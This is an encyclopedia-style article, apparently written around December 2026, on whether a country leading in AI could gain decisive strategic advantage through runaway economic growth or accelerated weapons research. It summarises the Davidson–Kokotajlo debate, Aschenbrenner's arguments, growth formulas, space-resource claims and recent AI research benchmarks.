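# Decisive advantage through AI-driven economic and industrial growth

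## What it means to win by growing

Decisive advantage through growth is the idea, from the study of artificial intelligence (AI) and international security, that the country with the most advanced AI could come to dominate all others by outgrowing them. Its economy, industry and science would expand so fast, and for so long, that rivals could neither catch up nor resist. The country would not need a single decisive weapon. Most people who write about this have the United States and China in mind, and their disagreements matter for practical choices, such as which chips to export, how many power plants to build and how much of a defence budget to spend on AI.

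Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, at least as well as they do it. Definitions differ on how capable the AI must be. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from a Washington security think tank, requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks, while *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) measures AGI against the most competent humans. Neither definition requires the AI to do physical work. An AI that can design a factory still needs people or robots to build it, so an analysis of growth needs a broader definition. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, counts the automation of physical labour as part of the change. Superintelligence is a further step, AI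 that is far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work. Rendall and colleagues suggest the gap might be as wide as the one between people and fieldmice.

The usual term for winning, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he wrote that an actor has one when it holds "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". That is a very high bar, though the "other" advantages could include wealth. Advocates of a race to AGI use softer phrases. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has written of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, of a "decisive economic and military advantage" in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, treats all these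 phrases as equivalent because the aim in each case is to settle whose values shape the future. They are not quite the same, though, because a country can be much stronger than its opponent and still fail to get its way, as Mateusz points out about the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq.

### The bomb and the power grid

Much of the American debate treats AGI as a superweapon like the atomic bomb, a discrete capability that gives its first holder overwhelming power. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two levels of power that such a weapon might confer. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, for instance with a cyberweapon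 that suddenly wrecks a country's critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", nuclear deterrence would fail too, perhaps because new sensors reveal every submarine or missile defences stop any retaliation. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, raised a similar prospect before a Senate subcommittee, a "wonder weapon" that emerges suddenly and makes a crippling first cyber strike possible. If AGI is like this, the dangerous period comes before anyone has it, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to consider sabotage or attacks on data centres while they still can.

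The comparison with the bomb has weak points. Graylin objects in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that AI development has no finish line, that competitors can and will replicate whatever AGI turns out to be, and that even the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. CNAS allows that AGI might arrive without any single moment that an outsider could observe. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that superintelligence would be more than a new weapon because it would speed up all later military innovation, which seems closer to the role of an arms industry than to that of a bomb.

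Economists more often compare AI to electricity. *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from the Bennett School at Cambridge, classes AI as a general-purpose technology, one that improves many industries over time, usually after slow and wide adoption. Electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity, and digital technology changed how most people work and shop only after telecommunications improved. On this account, AI too will need many complementary investments. It also depends on equipment that no country makes alone, as about two thirds of world trade in manufactures consists of components. If AI is a general-purpose technology, the advantage goes to whoever uses it most widely, which is also Graylin's conclusion. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, observe that if AI spread gradually through economies, as the technologies of the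 Industrial Revolution did, the leading state would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, judged that "marathoners", who expect AI to improve one sector after another, were the largest group among experts in both the United States and China. "Sprinters", among whom he put Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, expect AGI soon and think the first country to get it will probably stay ahead for good. "Skeptics" think AGI is decades off. His assessment dates from August 2025, and AI has advanced a good deal since.

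Some of Webster's sprinters expect AI to bring the same dominance as a superweapon, one that others cannot undo, but through economic growth. The early advantage he describes works through self-reinforcing productivity gains, which are the core of the growth-dominance view. People who hold this view expect AI to improve every industry at once, much as electrification did.

Electricity made workers more productive, but it did not give any country dominance over the world. Those who think AI could do so argue that sufficiently capable AI would do the work itself, so money spent on chips and robots would in effect buy more workers. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this as turning capital into labour, and they infer that a nation's power will depend on how capable its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them on. The extra workers would produce more output, some of which would pay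 for more chips and robots. A country that could keep this loop to itself would pull further ahead of the others. If the technology leaked or the country sold it, others could start the same loop, and AI's effect on the balance of power would start to look more like electricity's.

Writers often treat weapons and growth as a single source of advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) sorts expert opinion and puts both under one "dominance doctrine". Its list of what advanced AI might give its owner includes an explosion in production capacity alongside bioweapons and drone swarms. This grouping fairly reflects how people argue, but it obscures the question of whether growth would be enough without the weapons. The three positions also lead to quite different expectations about how much warning and choice a rival would have.

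| | Superweapon framing | General-purpose framing | Growth-dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of advantage | One discrete capability, such as a cyberweapon or a way to find submarines | Wide adoption of AI across industries | Output, machines and research that feed further growth |
| Time to take effect | Sudden, once the capability exists | Decades | Years, perhaps a decade |
| Visibility to rivals | Low; it may come as a surprise | High; companies sell the technology openly | Mixed; factories and power plants show, research inside companies may not |
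| What a rival can still do | Sabotage the project beforehand, little afterwards | Copy, buy and adopt | Copy, trade with others to match the leader's size, or interfere before the gap grows too wide |

### Growth that speeds up

Ordinary economic growth is roughly exponential, meaning output rises by about the same percentage each year, so each doubling takes as long as the one before. Forethought notes that in recent history countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. Two countries that grow at the same percentage rate keep their relative sizes. For example, the American economy is about eight times as large as the British, and a century of equal growth would not change that ratio.

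Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives an example in which AI does all the research on AI. The quality of AI software first doubles in four and a half months, and each later doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. Nine doublings therefore take around 17 months, instead of the more than 40 they would take at the initial pace. By the end, the percentage rate of improvement is over ten times what it was at the start.

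Under superexponential growth, a lead can widen even though both sides follow the same rule and neither changes its policy or makes a mistake. Suppose a country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy, and neither goods nor ideas cross borders. A country with an output of 2 starts out growing at 4 percent a year, and its neighbour, with an output of 1, at 2 percent. After 20 years the larger country's output has reached 10 and the smaller's about 1.7. Four years later they are at 50 and 1.9, so the ratio between them has gone from two to one to 26 to one.

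After 25 years the same arithmetic makes the larger economy infinite, which is absurd. Ord (2026) studies curves of this kind for AI capability in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and doubts that anyone in the field takes the infinity literally. Such a model can still fit part of the real path well, and better than an exponential would, until a limit missing from the equation takes over. Ord also shows that some superexponential curves eventually overtake every exponential but remain finite at every date.

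The toy example shows how superexponential growth would affect a rivalry, but not whether any economy will grow that way. Forethought finds such growth plausible but acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. The example also depends heavily on its assumption about borders. Once countries trade, the trading bloc grows as a unit, and the combined economy of the rest of the world may be larger than that of a small group of leading countries.

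### Being rich, being advanced and being strong

A country has economic superiority when it produces more than others, technological superiority when it can make or do things that they cannot yet, and military superiority when it can defeat them in war. These often go together, but not always. The Netherlands leads the world in lithography through ASML, whose machines are essential for making the most advanced chips, but it is neither an economic giant nor a great military power. Forethought uses ASML as an example of how much the United States would have to rediscover if it stopped trading with everyone else.

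Converting one kind of superiority into another takes work and can fail. CNAS's main caution about AGI is that a state that built it would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence, so the AI must perform particular valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives. Economic growth and productive capacity come first on its list of five ways AGI could shift the balance between Washington and Beijing. The others are influence over the information people see, new military capabilities, loss of control over AI systems, and the political effects that follow from all of these. The distinction between kinds of superiority also matters when reading the numbers in this field. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a summary of a RAND model in which a lead can widen until the follower cannot restore the balance, warns that the model traces gaps in income and leaves out military and geopolitical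 power.

The growth-dominance view has two forms, which differ in how much of this conversion they require. In one, economic size is enough. Forethought considers a leader that ends up with more than 99 percent of world output and could thereby gain a decisive strategic advantage without acting aggressively or breaking any international norm. In the other, growth matters because of the science and weapons it produces. Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to compress decades of military progress into a few years, while robot factories build the resulting weapons in enormous numbers.

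Different evidence would count against each version. Dominance by size requires an enormous gap in output, and it would be less plausible if poorer countries could keep copying the leader, or if a rival with a shrunken economy could still protect itself with nuclear missiles. Aschenbrenner's version could come true with a much smaller gap, since he thinks a lead of a year or two in superintelligence might be enough. But it requires far more capable weapons, which on his account would have to defeat even a nuclear deterrent.

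As of December 2026, AI coding agents do a crucial part of the engineering at the companies that build AI. Rendall and colleagues think this is arguably the early stage of an intelligence explosion, a loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. A few researchers maintain that AGI is already here. But in July 2026 the Bennett School judged that AI had yet to prove itself as a source of economic growth.

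## The case that one country could outgrow all others

Tom Davidson's August 2025 essay for Forethought makes the fullest case that economic size alone could be enough for a decisive advantage. He called the essay speculative and said that he held its conclusions lightly. He considered what the economics would allow and set aside whether other countries would use force to stop a rival from pulling ahead.

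If output buys chips and robots that do the work of extra people, that loop alone would produce fast growth at a fairly steady rate. For growth to speed up, technology has to improve as well. Roodman (2020) gives an example in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. An economy begins with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it doubles its labour, capital and skills, which doubles output, and its researchers double what it can make from the same inputs, which brings output to four. With four times as much to invest, the economy then adds four units to each input, including technology, instead of one. Each input goes from two units to six, and output goes from four to 36. Output therefore grows ninefold in the second generation, compared with fourfold in the first.

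### A formula for runaway growth

The rule from the earlier toy example, that a country's growth rate is proportional to its output, leads to a short formula. Write Y for output, t for time in years and k for a constant. The growth rate is kY, so the economy adds output at a rate of kY times Y:

dY/dt = kY²

Dividing both sides by Y² shows that 1/Y falls by the same amount, k, every year. An economy that starts at Y₀ therefore has 1/Y = 1/Y₀ − kt. Turning this upside down gives the equation that Davidson uses to plot the futures of the United States, China and Britain:

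Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Suppose a leader has an output of 1 and grows at 3 percent a year, so k is 0.03. Under the same equation, a follower with an output of 0.6 grows at 1.8 percent. As before, the two do not trade or learn from each other.

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3% | 0.6 | 1.8% | 63% |
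| 20 | 2.5 | 7.5% | 0.9 | 2.8% | 73% |
| 30 | 10 | 30% | 1.3 | 3.9% | 88% |
| 33 | 100 | 300% | 1.5 | 4.4% | 99% |

Almost all of the divergence again comes in the last few years. The follower reaches an output of 1, where the leader began, after about 22 years, and it stays 22 years behind from then on. But the gap in output widens rapidly because the leader's output grows more and more over a 22-year span.

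Here too the leader's output becomes infinite, four months after the last row of the table. Shortly before that, output would have to rise from 1,000 to 10,000 in 11 days, and nobody can build factories and power plants that fast. Roodman traces the infinity to the calculus, which treats innovation as an endless series of tiny steps that spread around the world instantly. Real inventions take time to adopt, and any delay, however short, keeps output finite. Energy and raw materials can also run short. When he added exhaustible natural resources to one of his simulations, output shot up and then collapsed.

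Such a curve can mislead when read too literally. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted one to world population and projected that the population would become infinite in 2026. Instead, the population growth rate peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020.

Davidson's argument doesn't require infinite growth. Growth has to speed up only until the doubling time is a small fraction of the time by which the follower trails the leader. He imagines a leader whose economy is 50 percent larger than the follower's, which puts it 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of about 3 percent. If both later reach a stage where output doubles every two years, and the follower is still 14 years behind, the leader will be seven doublings ahead. Its economy will then be 128 times as large and produce more than 99 percent of their combined output. How fast robots and factories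 could multiply is a separate question, though Davidson thinks they might double in weeks at the limits of technology.

### Why half the world is the threshold

The table treats the follower as a single isolated country, but real countries trade, and a trading bloc grows as one economy. A leader that is only the largest single country could therefore fall far behind a bloc of the others. Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, notes that no country today earns more than a quarter of world output. If the United States had that quarter and tried to grow alone, the other countries could form a bloc three times its size. Under the formula above, with America starting at 1 and the bloc at 3, the bloc would reach 300 after 11 years, while America would reach about 1.5.

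Davidson concludes that a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output. It could then refuse to trade with the rest of the world and still outgrow it, which would let it hold out for trade terms that preserve its lead. A country with a smaller share lacks this leverage. Davidson doubts that the United States could get past half by bargaining with other countries one at a time. If the talks failed, it would face isolation and a shrinking share of the world economy. The natural compromise would leave everyone's share unchanged, and a century of trade has not given the United States a majority of world output.

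Davidson thinks a lead in AI might allow one country to reach half of world output. He applies to today's economies the eightfold rise in Britain's share of world output during the Industrial Revolution. The ratio of American output to everyone else's is now about one to three. Multiplying the American side by eight makes it eight to three, which would give the United States about 72 percent of the total. The same step would take China from a fifth to two thirds. The analogy is loose because Britain started from about 1 percent, and a small economy can multiply its share without displacing much of anyone else's. Britain's rise also took four centuries, from 1500 to 1900.

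A group of allies could pass half of world output without any such leap. By Davidson's figures, the United States has about 25 percent of world output, the European Union 15, Japan 4, Britain 3, Canada 2 and Australia 1.5. Together they have 50.5 percent, so the bloc would fall below half if Canada alone stayed out. South Korea and other friendly economies could widen the margin, but each additional government would also have to agree on whom to exclude.

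### What it would cost to stop trading

The formula also treats output as a single quantity, as if a country with enough of it could make anything. But an economy needs roads, solar panels, robots and chip-making machines, and no country makes all of them.

Davidson accepts that a sudden break would be expensive. He gives the example of output falling threefold everywhere, after which a country that had more than half of the world economy would still have more than half. He thinks the leader would more likely separate gradually, with its output still rising but more slowly than with full trade. The leader might also never need to separate, if the threat of doing so won it good enough terms.

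He also expects the leader to recover quickly. An economy that kept doubling every year would make up a threefold loss in about 19 months, and one that kept doubling every month would need about seven weeks. That is too optimistic if the hyperbolic formula holds, because a smaller economy also grows more slowly. After losing two thirds of its output, the leader would grow at a third of its old rate. Recovery would take four times as long as doubling would have taken without the loss, so about four years in the first case. A government might still accept this for lasting dominance, but it would have to explain to voters why they were giving up several years of extraordinary growth.

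### Copying, theft and the location of factories

Davidson finds the objection about technological diffusion much harder to answer, and says he is more uncertain here than anywhere else in the essay. A country behind the frontier can copy discoveries that a country at the frontier has to make for itself. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century because they could adopt technology that already existed.

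AI technology leaks to rivals in several ways. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that worked through problems at length before answering, it published a graph showing how performance rose with the computing power used for each answer. Davidson thinks the graph alone made it much easier for others to build similar systems. When companies sell access to a model, foreign developers can train their own models on its answers. Spies and hackers are hard to keep out, and a company that sells millions of robots or phones can't stop a rival from taking one apart.

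A government could try to stop all this, but its own companies would be working against it. An American firm that sells an advanced machine abroad makes money and adds to American output, but other firms in the buyer's country also learn something about how to build one. That learning costs the seller nothing, yet it reduces America's share of the future world economy. To outgrow the world, the United States would have to block many profitable sales or charge foreigners for everything their countries might learn from the sales. Davidson thinks charging for this learning is possible in principle but would take very impressive coordination.

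He goes further and expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if American companies are well ahead in AI. Their AI would do a great deal of the thinking, but producing goods would also require workers, machines and raw materials, and most of the world's workers and factories are in other countries. In his example, American AI systems tell workers in Germany how to use their existing machines to build better robots. Those robots can then build the next generation in Germany, and so on. If a single American company controlled the AI, it could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains. If several companies competed for German customers, the German manufacturers might keep most of the gains. The US government could forbid the sales, but this would cost American companies much of their revenue and might send the business to Chinese competitors.

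Who owns the factories could matter more than where they are. Davidson leaves open whether American companies might buy most of the world's factories over time, or instruct their AI systems not to help foreigners copy anything. Either would weaken the argument from geography, although a government can still tax or seize factories on its territory.

He therefore concludes that the leading country would need a deliberate effort to outgrow the rest of the world. He thinks it probably could, but only if it held more than half of world output, accepted some short-term loss, and acted as a unit to keep its technology from spreading. He does not expect the United States to do this through ordinary politics, because shutting out other democracies would make Americans poorer and offend many of their values.

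Davidson describes two situations in which the effort might happen anyway. In the first, a small group could seize power, use obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy, and forbid any trade that helped outsiders catch up. In the second, which he considers most likely, the United States and its allies could join together to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending the export controls they already place on AI chips. A Chinese-led bloc could do the same. The title of his essay is a little misleading, since the winner in the second situation would be an alliance.

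### After the winners, the next split

An alliance also faces the risk that some of its members will later outgrow the others. If 100 people hold equal shares of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. By the same arithmetic, 26 of the 51 could then break away and outgrow the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might prefer a world in which no group ever outgrows the rest.

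Davidson answers that people do take risks of this kind. Those who stage coups, for example, make the next coup more likely. He adds that members of a bloc might use AI to make binding promises not to split it again. He puts more weight on two other points. A bloc that shares an ideology, such as liberal democracy, may trust that no smaller group within it will find an equally strong reason to exclude the others. And if the winner is a single country, its government can prevent half the economy from breaking away.

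The last answer would not help America's allies. By Davidson's figures, the United States makes up almost exactly half of the allied bloc, so once the bloc had outgrown everyone else, America would be close to being able to outgrow its allies. A Japanese or German minister who accepted the general argument would want some guarantee against this before helping to shut out China.

### Does copying speed up too?

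Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has argued since 2019 that secrets may leak too slowly for the follower to catch up. His original argument assumed that AI would bring change like that of the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. A 30-year lead would have been overwhelming at several points in the industrial era, and at the assumed speeds a lead of four months to three years would give the same advantage. Spying and leaks depend on people, who still need time to win trust, change jobs or understand what they have stolen, so Kokotajlo saw little reason to expect spying and leaks to speed up as much.

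Kokotajlo raised a similar objection to Davidson's essay when the two debated it in 2025. Suppose a country with superintelligence is making progress at 100 times the normal rate and sells a new machine. Foreign engineers buy one, take it apart and work out how to manufacture it, but this takes them about as long as it always has, and by then the machine is obsolete. Kokotajlo also expected fewer leaks, because AI systems would do the secret work and hardly any people would know enough to reveal it. On these assumptions, he thought even a fairly small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it.

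If a follower travels the same path as the leader but one year later, and output doubles every year, the leader is twice as large. If output doubles every month, the same one-year lag contains 12 doublings, and the leader is 4,096 times as large. Cutting the lag to three months would reduce the ratio to eight, and the follower would have to cut it to one month to keep the ratio at two. The leader's advantage therefore depends on how much the lag shrinks as growth speeds up.

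Davidson argued that copying would keep up with invention, because the copiers would have AI too. Someone who copies a machine can study the machine itself, which its inventor could not, and he saw no reason why AI should speed up invention more than imitation. If both became 100 times faster, a copy that used to take three years would take 11 days. He also suspected that theft had always mattered less than open selling and publishing, which would continue for as long as companies wanted customers.

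Kokotajlo turned out to be picturing a follower country of unaided people facing a superintelligence, while Davidson was picturing one with AI almost as good as the leader's. Davidson estimated that in a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead might be like having 1,000 times as many researchers who also think four times faster. He conceded that German firms using Chinese AI from six months earlier might well fail to keep up in those conditions. But he expected the software explosion to reach a limit, after which the followers' AI would become about as good as the leader's. If robots and factories still had years of growth left, the followers would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo expected industrial growth to overlap with the intelligence explosion, so that the leader would already hold more than half of the useful machines by the time anyone caught up.

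Davidson also pointed out that if several American companies competed to sell the best AI, German firms could use it to copy American inventions and would not be six months behind. A single American project that made its own inventions would have a strong reason to forbid this. The case that one country could outgrow the world is therefore much stronger if a single project controls the best AI than if several companies sell it.

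Kokotajlo (2021), in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (the initials stand for decisive strategic advantage), corrects a mistake in his 2019 argument, where he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compares two projects that keep their ideas to themselves to identical cars that accelerate up a motorway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the second stays three seconds behind, just as the follower in the table above stays 22 years behind. If the leader instead makes only a tenth of the discoveries it uses, and the rest come from public research that both projects use, its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

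He still thinks a shorter lead is enough when everything moves faster. But the correction makes such a lead harder to keep unless the leader produces a large share of the world's progress by itself. A superintelligent project that had left everyone else's research behind would meet that condition, but Davidson's essay is about countries, and a country whose companies sell, publish and hire across borders would not meet it. On present evidence, Davidson's view that diffusion is strong unless someone works hard to prevent it seems the better default. Kokotajlo's view becomes more plausible the longer one project can keep superintelligence to itself.

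### Claiming the Sun

Davidson's other argument is that a country could use a temporary lead to take resources that nobody owns yet, even if growth did not keep accelerating. Some of these resources are on Earth, such as those in the high seas, but by far the largest is sunlight. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that could collect the rest might in principle raise output about a billionfold, if it had enough materials.

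This could make a country dominant only if the race into space were winner-takes-all. By default, a country with 60 percent of world output might be able to claim about 60 percent of the solar system, especially since other countries would see the stakes and hurry to claim their own share. Its relative position would then be no better than before. Davidson thinks a first mover might claim more than that, but does not try to settle the question.

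Even dividing the solar system among countries in proportion to their economic output could make an existing lead permanent. Suppose a country is far ahead in technology and produces 90 percent of world output. Eventually it will reach the limits of what technology can do, the others will catch up, and its technological advantage will fade. But if it has claimed 90 percent of the solar system by then, the others will still have far less energy.

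The first mover might get more than its share. Stone's *3 stages of competition for the long term future* considers a swarm of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Machines build the collectors from asteroids, and the swarm then powers more mining and the building of more collectors. In his example, someone invests $500 million in the first collectors. After four years the collecting area is about 80 times as large, and a rival who starts only then has to spend $40 billion to match it. An owner could also place collectors closer to the Sun, where they would shade everyone else's.

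The example depends on the rival waiting four years. One reader objected that anyone who could build self-copying industry in space could also build it on Earth, and that countries with this technology would all race to expand and would not give each other even a year's head start. Stone replied that a weaker country might gamble on space while the stronger ones were busy on Earth. Davidson commented that there may be so much room for growth on Earth that a leader could become dominant before space mattered.

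Stone has since looked at the question more closely with Avi Parrack and Fin Moorhouse, in a paper whose abstract appears in Forethought's *Our research*. They put the chance that growth in space gives the first mover a big but recoverable lead at about 85 percent, and that it makes a decisive strategic advantage possible at about 5 percent. Growth of this kind is still some way off. Forethought thinks even data centres in orbit, a far smaller undertaking, are unlikely to reach a meaningful scale before 2030.

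A first mover could improve those odds by keeping other countries from leaving Earth. Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (Moorhouse, 2025) examines one method, in which a country that had already settled beyond Earth would fill low orbit with debris. Rockets leaving Earth spend only minutes in the debris zone, and Moorhouse estimates that today's debris would destroy about one in two million. Even after a severe accidental chain of collisions, the cost of a successful launch might rise by only some 28 percent. To stop conventional launches altogether, a country would need around a million tons of debris in the most harmful sizes, while all the human-made objects now in orbit weigh about 15,000 tons. No country could put a million tons into orbit quickly or in secret, and better shielding might protect rockets even from that much.

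### Could a company do it?

*How to make the future better* extends the worry about unclaimed resources to companies, and Davidson ends his essay by asking whether one company could outgrow the world. Hadshar notes that no company today earns even 1 percent of world output, so a company would have to grow much more than a country would. But diffusion would be less of a problem for a company, because it can decide not to sell something, while a country has to restrain thousands of firms that want to sell.

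A company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get one by automating its own research before its competitors did, then buying up most of the world's AI chips or winning favourable regulation. Before the monopoly lapsed, it would have to acquire more machines, buildings and equipment than everyone else combined. Davidson puts the world's stock at about $400 trillion, far too much to buy, so the company would have to start with perhaps $1 trillion of equipment that could build copies of itself. If it had nine months, its stock would need to double every month, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. If its stock doubled once a year, which is closer to what Davidson expects soon after AGI, the company would have to keep its monopoly for almost nine years.

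He later revised this in the company's favour. He decided that the relevant moment is the end of the intelligence explosion, when the company's AI would be much better at designing machines that multiply quickly. He still thinks the outcome is unlikely, though surprisingly plausible. The company's national government would have to stand by while the company gained enough industrial capacity to become a military power.

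## The case that growth wins by way of science and weapons

Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness, the best-known early statement of the growth-dominance view, describes a route to dominance that doesn't require more than half of world output or years of patience, as outgrowing the world by size alone would. It begins with billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians, all smarter than the best people in their fields, working on military technology day and night. Aschenbrenner expects them to make a century's worth of military progress in less than ten years. At that pace, the armies of the twentieth century would have gone from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, to supersonic fighters, nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles a couple of years after that, and then to stealth aircraft and precision strikes.

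Factories come second. Once robots can do all physical labour, Aschenbrenner thinks the leader's economy could plausibly grow by tens of percent a year. Its robot factories could then make millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones, so the leader would have better weapons than its rivals and far more of them.

Aschenbrenner's main evidence for the value of a technological lead is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly as many troops, tanks and guns in the field as the American-led coalition. It had also had plenty of time to dig in, and an attacker normally wants three to five times as many troops as a defender in prepared positions. The coalition still won the ground war in 100 hours. By his figures, it lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He puts the coalition's technological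 lead at 20 to 30 years, including in guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, sensors and tank sights.

If AI compressed a century of progress into a decade, two or three years of research would produce what used to take twenty or thirty. He therefore claims that a lead of "a year or two or three" in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's lead over Iraq. In a very fast intelligence explosion, he thinks a few months might be enough. He grants that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress, but he argues that a decisive advantage doesn't require godlike technology.

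The comparison leaves out the work of building the weapons. In 1991 the coalition already had its better weapons in service, with crews who had trained on them for years. A side with a two-year lead in superintelligence would be ahead in research but would still have to build its weapons.

### Weapons a rival cannot prepare for

New research may give the leader an advantage before it has many new weapons, if the follower doesn't expect them. Strategists call it technological surprise when a state meets a capability that it did not know was possible or did not expect its opponent to have. A government can prepare for faster missiles by buying better radar, but it can't fund a countermeasure to a capability it has never thought of, run exercises against it, or tell its spies what to look for. Germany kept sending secret orders on its Enigma machines throughout the Second World War because its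 commanders trusted the cipher, while British codebreakers read much of the traffic.

But the advantage of surprise is temporary, because the first open use of a weapon proves that it can be built, which tells foreign scientists where to look. The leader would have to win before they caught up, or keep the capability hidden. Automated research might also produce a series of surprise weapons, so that by the time a rival had countered one, it would already face the next. Aschenbrenner puts more weight on kinds of weapons that nobody has yet imagined than on better drones or hacking.

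### From a finding to a fielded force

A discovery usually has to pass through six steps before it changes a war, and AI does not speed them all up equally.

| Step | What AI can speed up | What still takes physical time |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Calculation, simulation, reading the literature | Very little |
| Experiment | Choosing experiments and analysing results | Building apparatus, growing cells, waiting for reactions |
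| Prototype | Design and control software | Making and assembling parts |
| Testing | Simulated trials | Flights, wear and ageing, trials against a live opponent |
| Production | Factory planning, control of robots | Building plants, mining, transport |
| Training | Simulators, tactics, software for uncrewed weapons | Exercises, and changes in how people command |

Suppose a weapon takes ten years to field, four for thinking and design and six for physical work. If AI makes the thinking and design 100 times faster but doesn't speed up the physical work, the weapon still takes 4/100 + 6 years, or just over six. Even infinitely fast thinking would not bring the total below six years. To fit a century of military progress into a decade, the physical work would also have to go about ten times faster.

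A country with vast numbers of automated researchers could speed up weapons development by running many experiments side by side, replacing some tests with simulations, and favouring designs that need the least physical work. War also shortens the development cycle. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, reports that Ukrainian drone makers, who are in direct contact with units at the front, now release new versions within weeks. Other weapons are harder to speed up because nobody can test them realistically before a war. The political scientist James Fearon raises this problem as an objection to any plan for disarming a nuclear rival, in the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*.

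Military writers disagree about what the last step requires. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), from the American technology-policy group SCSP, puts speed first and predicts that a force able to change its tactics overnight will crush one that waits years for new equipment. *Modern War Journal* (2026), from the Modern War Institute at West Point, warns that an army with new technology but no doctrine for using it is vulnerable. Autonomous weapons would shorten this step, since a software update can retrain a million drones at once, but their commanders would still have to learn what the drones can and can't do.

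### What AI did for research in 2026

The first step, theory, has already sped up a great deal. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from experts, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them without hints, at an average cost of under $3. Several more of its answers appeared wrong at first, but the experts checked and found that the errors were in their own solutions. Without web access, it solved 46.

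These calculations use known methods to extend a known result. Chandra and colleagues write that AI agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by themselves, although they have solved famous open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. In these physicists' experience, agents choose problems poorly and do not readily switch to a better one when the first proves too hard.

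Whole research projects are much harder for AI agents. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) turned 56 projects by working physicists into tasks in which an agent has to read the literature, plan the work, carry it out and write a paper. The physicists had spent an average of about 270 days on each project. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 27 percent of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 23 percent. Astra rarely failed because it didn't know the physics. More often it reasoned carelessly, for instance by checking a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption. An automated weapons laboratory that made such mistakes would need many physical tests to find them.

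The same results show how much a modest lag can matter. The best Chinese model in the comparison, Kimi K3.1 Pro, passed 6.5 percent, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model.

Research on AI itself matters most to Aschenbrenner's argument, because he expects it to produce the superintelligence that does everything else. In September 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, OpenAI's agents did 3.1 days of work for every day its researchers worked. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed at 75 percent of difficult coding tasks in the software that runs finished models, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*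 (2026). The 46 percent was double the figure for March.

These figures measure how much work the agents do, not how fast AI improves. Agents can take over half of the short tasks without speeding up AI progress much if the other half, or the supply of chips, limits the overall pace. The trend supports Aschenbrenner's view, but agents that complete half of a set of afternoon-long tasks are still far from a billion superhuman scientists.

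### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

A real case of technological surprise came on 5 December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies told the US government before making the announcement. They named no algorithms, and *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they will not publish their methods.

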